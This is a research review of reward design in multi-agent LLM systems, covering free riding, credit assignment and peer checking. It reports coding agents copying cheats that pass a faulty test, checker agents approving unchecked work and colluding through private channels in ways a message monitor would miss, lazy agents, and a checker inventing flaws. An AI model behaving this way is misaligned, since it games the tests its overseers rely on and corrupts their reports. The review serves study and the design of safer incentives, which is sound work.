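Agents can copy rule-breaking as well as answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

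When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

That gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt its teammates too. So Vaid also planted cheats in the record. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the team experiment, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

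The only thing resembling a reward for the agents was the "accepted" label, which depended on whether an agent's own code passed the visible tests. In form, that is an absolute individual reward. The agents received no points, team reward or prize for beating others.

The prospect of getting this label seems to have encouraged agents to cheat even when they had nobody to copy. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions explained how code was accepted. Agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 cases when the record was empty and their instructions didn't include that explanation.

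Vaid also varied the label on the teammate's cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. So approval made a difference, but most agents copied the cheat even when they knew it had been penalized. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One likely reason for the copying is that agents learned from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

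A warning from an honest teammate helped most when the cheat had no label: 20% of agents then cheated after the warning, compared with 82% when the record said the cheat had been accepted. These results show that approval spreads cheating, but Vaid did not compare individual and team rewards, so they don't show which would spread it more.

### When seeing more of the others helps

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could observe, from none to all. Ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, played six games for 20 rounds each. The agents couldn't send messages.

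The table gives each group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the number game the score is negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Game | No agent observes another | Every agent observes all others |
|---|---|---|
| Pick numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Try an unknown option or take a safe one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Hunt together or alone | 2,082 | 2,408 |
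| Pay into a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Pay for a project that needs a minimum total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Go to a bar that may be overcrowded | 192 | 125 |

More information improved the results of the first two games and worsened those of the last three. The hunting game showed no reliable trend. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to agents responding to what they see others do. This helps if the common behavior is good for the group and hurts if it isn't.

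The shared pool shows how free riding spreads. In each round, an agent has 20 tokens and can put any number into the pool. Each token it contributes returns half a token to the agent and five to the group as a whole. The totals in the table imply that agents contributed about 66% of their tokens when they couldn't see each other and about 29% when they could see everyone. An agent gained the same amount by keeping a token in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the drop.

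The games differed in their rules and available actions as well as their payoffs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a reward. It also used only one model, and a larger or newer one might not imitate others in the same way.

Agents estimating a fact can herd less when they hear from more of the others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, modeled groups whose members start with independent estimates and then influence each other. If everyone pays attention to the same one or two prominent agents, the group's estimate can be no better than the average of eight independent ones, however large the group. If attention is spread widely and every agent hears from about the same number of others, the group uses nearly everyone's information. They got similar results with language models, moving groups between herding and good collective judgment by changing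 whom the agents paid attention to, without changing any reward.

### Changing the payoffs

A few experiments give language models individual and collective payoffs in the same task. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents based on Llama 3.3 70B made decisions alone and in pairs that earned a joint reward. Each agent's half of the joint reward was 2.44 points per trial higher than what it had earned alone, compared with a gain of 1.44 points for people. But the paired agents also decided together, so the gain could come from combining two opinions rather than from sharing the reward.

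In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, 2026), groups of six agents paid into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of its target, a catastrophe might destroy whatever the agents had left. When the risk of catastrophe was zero, most models paid in less if told that only their own payoff mattered, but not if given more neutral wording. Changing the risk had little effect on what they paid, even for models that could identify which choice had the higher expected payoff. The prompt's wording about goals affected these agents more than the payoffs did.

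Models may also follow patterns from well-known games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a repeated game in which cooperating always earned a higher payoff. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds. People often betray their partners in the last round of the usual version of the game, where doing so earns a higher payoff.

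Other models do respond to payoffs, as Malenfant found, but in a choice about helping a partner and not about copying an answer.

None of these experiments directly tests whether individual rewards make models copy more than team rewards do. Researchers could test this by repeating Hung and Plott's experiment with language models. If an agent copies earlier answers when rewarded for its own accuracy but follows its own clue when rewarded for a correct majority, the reward explains the copying. If it copies equally often either way, habit is the better explanation. Researchers would need to run the test once with incentives stated in the prompt and again with rewards applied in training.

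## What goes wrong when the whole team shares one reward?

A team reward gives agents a reason to share what they know, but it also lets them benefit from work they leave to others.

### Free riding

Suppose five workers share a pot of money equally. Working costs a worker 1 and adds 3 to the pot. The worker gets back a fifth of the 3, or 0.6, and so loses 0.4, whatever the others do. If all five stay idle for this reason, each misses out on a gain of 2, because with everyone working the pot would hold 15 and each worker would get 3 after spending 1.

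Holmstrom (1982) analyzed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. In lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, Border lists two assumptions behind it: only the team's total output is visible, so pay can't depend on who worked, and the members' shares must always add up to that total.

Holmstrom's solution drops the second assumption by bringing in an outsider, whom economists call a principal. For example, the outsider could pay each worker 3 if the pot reaches 15 and otherwise keep everything. A worker who expects the other four to work then earns 2 by working and nothing by staying idle. However, a worker who expects the others to stay idle should stay idle too. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) adds that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work if the workers dislike risk.

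Free riding can be expensive. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* examines the payroll records of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams. It estimates that incentives and free riding within teams accounted for two-thirds of the bonus scheme's inefficiency.

### Copying the reward instead of dividing it

A training reward is only a number, so a developer can give all five agents the full 3 without spending more. Each agent then gains 2 by working and no longer benefits from free riding. Even when the reward is divided, an agent has no reason to stay idle if working carries no penalty.

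Copying the reward doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, though. Suppose X can send Y either a useful clause from a contract or filler. Y is right 90% of the time after getting the clause and 60% of the time after getting filler. Both agents get a reward of 1 when Y is right. X tries each message half of the time, so the average reward is 0.75. Training makes a message more likely when its reward is above the average and less likely when its reward is below it.

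| X sends | Y's answer | How often | Reward minus average | What X learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | Right | 45% | +0.25 | Send the clause more |
| Clause | Wrong | 5% | −0.75 | Send the clause less |
| Filler | Right | 30% | +0.25 | Send filler more |
| Filler | Wrong | 20% | −0.75 | Send filler less |

In 35% of attempts, X learns the wrong lesson, usually because Y succeeded in spite of the filler. The clause still earns 0.15 more than the average and the filler 0.15 less, so X should learn to send the clause given enough attempts. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves more generally that a copied reward pushes every agent in the right direction on average. However, what each agent learns also depends on the other agents' luck.

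If Y is right equally often whatever X does, X gets the same reward for a useless message as for silence, so training doesn't teach it to send better messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this as an open problem in the field, because nearly silent agents get as much credit as those doing the work.

Rewarding only the agent whose answer the team uses creates a different problem. Suppose agents X and Y are both right, and a program picks X's answer 80% of the time and Y's otherwise. X earns 0.8 on average, although the team would do just as well without X. Ben-Gal and Tong show that this rule trains agents to earn rewards by being picked, even at the other agents' expense.

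Developers can also run the team without an agent and credit the agent with the difference in results, its marginal contribution. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* with a "thinker" that works on a math problem and a "solver" that reads the thinker's notes and then answers the problem. They compared the solver's results with and without the notes. In some pairs, the solver did better alone, yet a shared reward would have given the thinker full credit for every right answer.

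In the main comparison, crediting the thinker this way raised all four models' accuracy on a standard math test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. The method also used more computation, because the solver had to answer again without the notes.

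A shared reward did slightly better in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), where several agents each covered one region of an image and another wrote the report. Team size may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because in a larger team each agent's shared reward depends less on its own actions. When Ben-Gal and Tong trained nine agents, they learned faster when each was credited for its own contribution than with a shared reward, but with three agents there was no clear difference.

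### Lazy agents

Training on a shared reward can also leave one agent doing almost nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Once one agent is doing well, another agent's attempts to learn may mostly lower the team's score, which teaches that second agent to do little. The agents in the study each saw only part of their surroundings, so an agent could also receive a reward for something a teammate had done out of its sight. The researchers got better results by training a network to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent.

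In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents among language models. They studied an existing training method in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on a math problem and share a reward for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, they hid one of its messages and checked how much the next message changed. The reasoner's influence rose slightly early in training, then fell almost to zero. The reasoner often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written.

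With a 7-billion-parameter model, pairs trained this way averaged 52.0% on seven math tests, compared with 55.1% for an agent trained alone. Adding the second agent therefore seems to have lowered performance.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the update for each conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn of the short one gets three times as much reinforcement. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so the formula can reinforce laziness.

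But when the answer is wrong, the formula also penalizes each turn of a short conversation more than each turn of a long one. Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite, which doesn't follow from their formula. The two effects could largely cancel out if short and long conversations succeed equally often, so the division may not explain much by itself.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it. The researchers also rewarded agents for influencing the next step and let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. Together, the changes raised the average to 58.4%. On one set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% when they kept the division and 45.3% without the reward for influence. They didn't test separate rewards for the two agents, so it is unclear how much of the laziness came from sharing a reward. Rewarding influence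 is also risky, because an agent can influence its partner by misleading it.

Low output per agent can come from duplicated work rather than laziness. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares debating models with human groups, in which each person tends to accomplish less as the group grows. The curves fitted to the data imply that four people accomplish between 2 and 3.5 times as much as one person, while four debating models accomplish at most 1.2 times as much as one. The models' answers were highly correlated, so an extra agent mostly repeated what the others had contributed. Changing the reward won't fix this unless it leads the agents to contribute different things.

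### Hiding bad news to keep the others working

Sharing a reward can even give an agent a reason to hide facts. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams* (Blanes i Vidal and Möller) presents an economic model of a team that chooses a project and then carries it out. The members share the revenue, so they all want the project to succeed, but each bears the cost of its own effort. A member works harder if it expects more from the project.

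Suppose X and Y split the revenue equally. Revenue is the project's value multiplied by their total effort, and an effort of *e* costs *e*²/2. Each does best with an effort of half the value it expects. Both favor project A, which they think has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth 4, or 8.8 on average. X then finds proof that A is worth only 4 and that project B is worth 5.

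| What X does | Project | X's effort | Y's effort | Revenue | X earns | Y earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the proof | B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Hides the proof | A | 2 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 10.8 | 3.1 |

X earns more by letting Y work too hard on the worse project, even though the pair would earn more in total if X told the truth. If B were worth more than about 5.4, the benefit of switching would outweigh the loss of Y's extra effort, and X would share the proof. X would always share good news about A, because it makes Y work harder. In a larger team of equal members, each member is more tempted to hide bad news because they have more colleagues to keep motivated.

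X would still be tempted to hide the proof even if X and Y each received the full revenue. It would earn 43.2 by hiding the proof and 37.5 by sharing it, because Y would still bear the cost of its own effort. The temptation disappears if effort is free, since Y then needs no encouragement. It could therefore affect AI agents that are each penalized for the computation they use, but not agents rewarded only for the team's score.

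Paying members to disclose bad news helps only partly. In the example, X would share the proof for a payment of 1.5, and Y would agree to pay it. But if A had seemed likely to be worth 25 instead of 10, X would want more than 13, while Y would earn only 9.4 from project B. Y would not pay more than it earned, so X would hide the proof unless Y was likely to find it too.

The team could instead let an outsider choose B unless somebody proves that A is better. Hiding proof in favor of B would then achieve nothing. But the team would sometimes have to carry out B when A looked more promising, so Blanes i Vidal and Möller recommend giving the outsider only part of the control.

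The model concerns teams whose members must keep working after the decision. It doesn't explain why the students in Stasser and Titus's study failed to pool their facts, since they had no project to carry out after choosing a candidate.

### Changing the payoffs so that everyone works

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a reward to stop free riding among language models. Their method, MAC-SPGG, is based on the public goods game, the kind of shared-pool game that Ilami and Heydari's agents played. Three agents work on a problem in turn, and each sees either the previous agent's answer or all the earlier ones. The last agent's answer is the team's answer. Agent *i* receives

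$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}C - P\,[C < B] + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the cost of the agent's work, $C$ is the team's score and $c_i$ is the score of the agent's own answer. Each of the $n$ agents gets an equal share of the team's return, and all of them receive a penalty $P$ if the team scores below the pass mark $B$. The last term, which is new, rewards an agent for the quality of its own answer, and rewards it more when the team does well.

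Liang and colleagues prove that if the return, the penalty and the new bonus are all large enough, the game has only one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team passes. The proof requires $\rho/n$, an agent's share of each extra point the team scores, to be larger than the cost of producing a point. Holmstrom's workers stay idle because their share (0.6) is smaller than the cost (1), so the proof doesn't cover the classic case of free riding.

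The method also requires a way to score each agent's own answer, which drops Holmstrom's assumption that only the total is visible. Scoring agents this way could work badly for sharing information, because an agent that passed on the decisive fact but answered wrongly itself would earn little of the bonus.

The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with and without the method.

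| Team | What each agent sees | MMLU without | MMLU with | GSM8K without | GSM8K with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous answer | 72% | 78% | 79% | 93% |
| Three different models | All earlier answers | 71% | 72% | 77% | 96% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | Previous answer | 71% | 78% | 77% | 94% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | All earlier answers | 68% | 80% | 74% | 95% |

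The gains on GSM8K are large, but a single Qwen3-8B agent scored 89%, or 92% after seeing a few worked examples. Three copies without the method therefore did worse than one, and most of the improvement only made up for that loss. The experiment compared the whole method with none of it, so it doesn't show how much the new bonus contributed or whether the agents had been free riding. The order of the agents also mattered. When the weakest model went last, accuracy on MMLU fell to between 44% and 56%, even with the new reward.

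### Training agents not to rely on their partners

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) kept the payoffs the same and changed how cautious the agents were. In their simplest example, two agents each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If X works and Y doesn't, X earns 0.6 and Y earns 1. Neither gains by changing its own behavior, so Y's free riding is stable.

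Their method, SRPO, trains each agent against an imaginary adversary that takes the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but must behave roughly as the real partner does. In theory, an agent that earns an uncertain payoff *u* then acts as if that payoff were worth

$$V = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\tau u}\right]$$

where a higher τ means more caution about the partner. Suppose X works 90% of the time. Y earns 0.9 on average by staying idle and 0.6 by working, so an ordinary agent would stay idle. With τ = 10, however, Y values staying idle at only about 0.23, because X might fail to work. Working still guarantees 0.6, so Y works.

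This caution lowers the team's combined reward from 1.6, when only one agent works, to 1.2, when both do. The extra work is wasted unless one of them fails, so removing free riding makes this team more reliable but less efficient. Qu and colleagues also analyzed a class of games in which every contribution adds to the result, and in those games more caution always increased the shared reward.

SRPO was tested in a simple cooking game in which agents shared a reward for putting onions in a pot but were penalized individually for moving and colliding. In all 30 runs of ordinary training, one agent learned to avoid moving and let its partner do the work. With SRPO, both agents worked and received more reward. Agents trained with SRPO also did well with partners from other runs, whereas two free riders from different runs got little done together.

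Qu and colleagues also trained small language models to debate math problems, then paired models that had not trained together. SRPO increased how often both agents ended with the right answer by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair. When one agent started right and the other wrong, they ended up both right more often and both wrong less often. These results suggest that the agents became harder to mislead, but the researchers measured accuracy in the debates, not how much each agent contributed.

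### Does mixing rewards combine the benefits?

Many employers try to prevent free riding by adding individual pay to team pay. In a 2009 study cited in *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, 525 of 1,780 US manufacturing plants used both individual and group measures of performance. These employers hope that individual pay will make people work and team pay will make them cooperate.

Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011), in *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, tested this hope with 304 students in 76 teams of four. Each team defended an area in a military simulation by shooting down enemy targets but not friendly ones. One member had half the team's workload and needed help from the others. Under team pay, each member received $10 if the team beat another team. Under mixed pay, each received $5 if the team won and another $5 for outscoring the person in the same seat on the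 other team.

Students on mixed pay worked faster and did more of their own tasks, but they made more mistakes and helped less. Each stepped in for a teammate about 1.3 fewer times on average, when the average across the whole experiment was 4.9. Their teams also performed somewhat worse overall. This last result depends on the scoring, which gave 5 points for a correct hit and took away 25 for a wrong one. Teams on mixed pay might have performed better than the others in a task that rewarded speed more and penalized mistakes less.

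Under mixed pay, students competed for the individual half against someone on another team, so helping a teammate did not help a rival. But helping did take attention away from their own targets. Mixed pay also cut the team reward from $10 to $5, which by itself made helping less worthwhile. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding an individual reward from the effect of halving the team reward.

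Barnes and colleagues did not test purely individual pay, but they describe an experiment by Quigley and colleagues (2007) that did. Among 60 pairs of students, individual pay and mixed pay both led to less information sharing than group pay, and did not differ significantly from each other. They also cite Wageman's 1995 study of 152 groups of maintenance workers, in which mixed pay lowered cooperation, effort and performance. But those workers were used to individual pay, and another experiment found that teams switching from competitive individual pay to group pay stayed uncooperative.

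Mixed pay seems to reduce free riding. In *Effort Choices between Group and Individual Tasks in Mixed Incentives*, adding individual pay to group pay increased people's total effort, while adding group pay to individual pay did not. For people, then, mixed pay tends to preserve the effort that individual pay encourages, but with less cooperation than under group pay.

This need not happen with AI agents. As the reward formula showed, adding an absolute individual reward doesn't weaken an agent's reason to share, as long as the team reward stays the same size and sharing takes almost nothing away from the agent's own work.

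## When do rewards lead agents to approve each other's errors?

In many teams, one agent does the work and another checks it. Suppose X writes a report on the two suppliers, and the company uses the report only if Z approves it. Some rewards lead Z to approve X's mistakes even if X and Z have made no deal.

### A worker, a checker and an employer

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyzes this problem with a model of an employer, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The employer can see that the parts have arrived but can't base anyone's pay on their true quality.

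If the engineer and the worker can't make a private deal, the employer can pay the engineer a fixed wage and cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults. The engineer then gains nothing by lying.

A private deal undermines this arrangement. Suppose the worker gets a bonus of 10 for a clean report. The worker can offer the engineer 4 to ignore the faults, and both gain. The employer could outbid the worker by paying the engineer more than 10 for reporting faults, but the pair would then earn more from faulty parts than from good ones, so they could agree to make faulty parts and split the money. In Tirole's example, the inspections become worthless and the employer does better without an engineer.

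Such collusion requires that the pair earn more in total from a false report than from an honest one, that they can share the gain, and that the employer cannot see the deal or prove that it happened. People seldom share the gain in cash. Tirole mentions workers who avoid strikes and complaints under a lenient foreman, and defense contractors who hire the officials they dealt with. Such favors are easier to exchange in a long relationship, which may be why some organizations rotate supervisors or bring in outside consultants.

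AI agents may have no money or jobs to offer each other. But if a company rewards a whole team for approved work, a reviewer on that team gains by overlooking another agent's mistakes, so the other agent doesn't have to offer the reviewer anything.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) includes a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop checking. A language model acting as the supervisor may stop checking without being paid.

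### Approval without checking

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents check each other's work for ten rounds. In each round, both agents complete a task, such as deciding whether some code has a bug, and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. But the logs are thousands of characters long and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

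The reward favors breaking the rules. An agent earns 10 if its verdict matches whether the other's work was actually right. If that work is right with probability *p*, an agent without evidence expects

$$10p \text{ from accepting} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10(1-p) \text{ from rejecting}$$

The model in the experiment solved about 86% of its tasks, so accepting earned an average reward of 8.6 and rejecting earned 1.4. An agent that accepts everything therefore earns most of the possible reward without catching any errors.

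Agents also have less incentive to check the work as the worker improves. Suppose an agent could give up some reward to find out whether the work was right. With *p* at 0.86, knowing this would raise its expected reward from 8.6 to 10, so it should give up no more than 1.4. If the worker were right 99% of the time, the agent should give up no more than 0.1.

The two agents formally share a reward. Each earns 10 when its own verdict is right and another 10 when the other's is right, so their totals are always equal. But an agent's verdict in a given round affects only the first 10. An agent would therefore have just as much reason to accept without evidence if it were rewarded only for its own accuracy, so an absolute individual reward is enough to cause the problem.

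The shared part of the reward gives agents a reason to be honest about their mistakes. If X knows its answer is wrong, X earns more when Y rejects it. This would change if the agents were rewarded for every approval. Luo and colleagues did not vary who received the reward, so this comparison is inferred from the payoffs rather than tested.

At first the agents followed the rules. Each time they rejected correct work, they received feedback that their verdict was wrong, and many then wrote private notes about relaxing the rules. By the sixth round, every untrained agent had accepted work without the log. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), which introduced the game, found that both agents did this in the same round at least once in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

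The reward seems to lead agents to start approving each other's errors. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested 45 pairs in a version of the game without rewards, and in ten rounds no pair accepted each other's work. But the reward normally comes with an explanation of which verdicts were wrong, so agents may be responding to the correction as much as to the points.

### Why a penalty for harm is not enough

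A designer might try to fix the reward by adding a penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues analyze a version in which a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. An agent without evidence still does better by accepting unless

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to grow quickly as the worker improves.

| How often the work is right | Extra penalty needed |
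|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The designer may not know how often the work is right, and that rate can change during training. But if the designer sets a very high penalty to be safe, such as 50, an agent that has checked the work and is 95% sure it is right should still reject it.

Luo and colleagues instead base the reward on whether the agent had the evidence that the rules require. A program checks whether the complete log arrived, and the agent is then scored as follows.

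| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |
| Complete log, work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |

Without the log, an agent now does better to reject the work than to approve it, however reliable the worker is. An agent that gets the log and judges the work correctly earns more than one that rejects everything.

The researchers used this score to train Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model. They also rewarded it for its own tasks, because its work got worse without that reward. Even though the agents still read about the old reward and received the old feedback during training, the share of rounds on new tasks in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The share of tasks they solved hardly changed. When paired with an untrained partner, trained agents accepted without the log in only 8.5% of their verdicts.

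The effect on errors is less impressive than it looks from these figures. The share of faulty work that the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4% after training, but in half of the test rounds the log could not arrive, and there the trained agents rejected nearly everything, good or bad. In the other half, where agents could send complete logs, the published percentages imply that they rejected 8 of 26 faulty pieces of work before training and 13 of 28 afterwards, so they still approved more than half of the faulty work.

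The new reward may partly explain this, because it depends on whether the log arrived and not on whether the agent read it carefully. If the work is right 86% of the time, an agent that receives the log and accepts the work without reading it earns an average of 0.72, compared with 1 for perfect judgment. The reward therefore gives agents a strong reason to insist on receiving evidence but a weaker one to study it.

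### When the habit outlasts the reward

Agents may keep approving unchecked work after doing so no longer benefits them. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted without the log in two rounds, saved their histories, and then continued each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the following rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
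|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine of 10 for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents' memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the work is right 86% of the time, the fine lowers the expected reward for accepting from 8.6 to −1.4, below the 1.4 expected from rejecting. Most pairs kept accepting, so the current reward can't explain their behavior. They had apparently learned that a summary was good enough. Cahyono studied only pairs that had picked up the habit within ten rounds, and slower pairs might drop it more easily.

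Tirole's reasoning about long relationships suggests replacing one of the partners, which can break up an exchange of favors. This did not reliably stop the approvals in Cahyono's experiments, because the agents weren't relying on such an exchange. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected its partner's work, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, many of the new pairs soon accepted each other's work again.

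The paired agents explicitly agreed to accept each other's work in only 9 of the 45 histories. In the rest, at least one agent had relaxed the rules on its own. A monitor that searches the agents' messages for an agreement would therefore have missed most of the cases, as it would miss the cheating that Vaid's coding agents picked up from one another.

Making it possible to follow the rules worked much better than the fines. Cahyono told agents they could now send complete logs, then planted faulty work. Two of the three models accepted it in none of their 45 cases, and the third accepted it in 2 of 45. Luo and colleagues' agents did far worse, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are harder to spot than planted faults.

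### When agents agree to collude

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered one of four players the chance to form a secret alliance, with either a private message channel or private strategic hints. The player had to choose a partner, and the alliance took effect only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of these offers, even though the offers described the advantage as secret and unfair to the others. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused, but they accepted between 49% and 100% of the time when a more neutral description left out the unfairness. Their refusals seem to have depended more on the wording than on what the alliance would do.

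Four small models then played two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. Once allies had a private channel, they challenged 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score per game tripled. Most of their messages included promises not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, where players gather apples and clean a shared river, the allies kept earning points while the other players' scores almost stopped rising.

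This is collusion in Tirole's sense, because the allies trade leniency and benefit each other at others' expense. It happened even though each player had its own score and there was no team reward. In Liar's Bar, the players were direct rivals. Competition gives two agents a reason to join forces against the rest, so designers can't rule out collusion by rewarding agents individually.

The desire to win explains only part of this behavior. Without the instruction to maximize points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, but it still always accepted the private channel. The eight openly available models accepted as often as before. In Liar's Bar, the hints also included advice that allies not challenge each other, so agents that accepted them may simply have been following advice. The private channel is better evidence because the agents wrote those promises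 themselves.

### What should a checker be paid for?

Suppose Z checks 100 of X's reports, of which 14 contain an error. The table shows what Z would earn under five rewards if it approved every report, flagged every report as faulty, or judged every report correctly.

| Z earns 1 for each | Approves all | Flags all | Judges all correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report approved | 100 | 0 | 86 |
| Verdict that matches a colleague who approves everything | 100 | 0 | 86 |
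| Right verdict | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Real error found | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Real error found, minus 1 for each false alarm | 0 | −72 | 14 |

If Z is rewarded for the team's result, and that means the number of approved reports, Z should approve everything. A better measure is whether the reports are right after X corrects the errors Z found. Z then has a reason to look for errors, but it can also rely on X to be right 86% of the time. If checking a report lowers Z's payoff by more than 0.14, Z does better to skip it, which is another form of free riding.

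**Agreement with peers.** Paying two checkers for giving the same verdict rewards them for agreeing even when they're wrong, as paying voters to agree does. If each checker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If both approve everything, they always agree, so they earn more by not checking, and they can do this without discussing it.

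Under a reward for **errors correctly found**, a checker that approves everything earns nothing. But if false alarms carry no penalty, Z can flag every report and earn as much as a perfect checker, leaving the company to sort through 86 false alarms. Subtracting 1 for each false alarm removes that incentive. It also makes the reward equivalent to rewarding correct verdicts, because Z's total is 86 lower than under that scheme, whatever Z does.

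Larger payments can make checking worthwhile for Z. Suppose 14% of X's reports are wrong, Z gets *v* for each real error it flags and loses *f* for each false alarm, and a check costs *k* and always reveals the truth. Z earns more by checking than by approving everything if 0.14*v* is more than *k*, and more than by flagging everything if 0.86*f* is more than *k*. If *k* is 0.5, *v* must be above about 3.6 and *f* above about 0.6. If X improves until only 1% of its reports are wrong, *v* must be above 50.

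The company could keep the payment lower by secretly planting errors, so that Z has more to find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions a theoretical proposal like this, in which an employer makes random changes and measures whether the checker reports them. X would need to have no share in Z's payment, because otherwise X could profit by making errors for Z to find.

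Reported errors must also be checked to confirm that they are real. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs and rewarded it for giving the same score as human experts. The checker could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score but citing flaws that did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made the checker's reward depend on that judgment too. The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model also produced those quality ratings, so part of the rise could come from the checker learning what that model rates highly.

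False alarms waste work, but wrong approvals can do more damage when developers use a checker's verdicts to train the worker. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting certain right answers mostly slowed learning, as random noise does, while consistently approving certain wrong answers sometimes made the worker's performance stop improving too early or collapse. The overall error rate didn't determine which of these happened. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and likewise found that the dangerous approvals are those the worker can learn to trigger. Designers who train a worker this way should therefore accept some extra false alarms to reduce wrong approvals.

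Duflo and colleagues' experiment shows that human checkers can do much better under different incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants ordinarily chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

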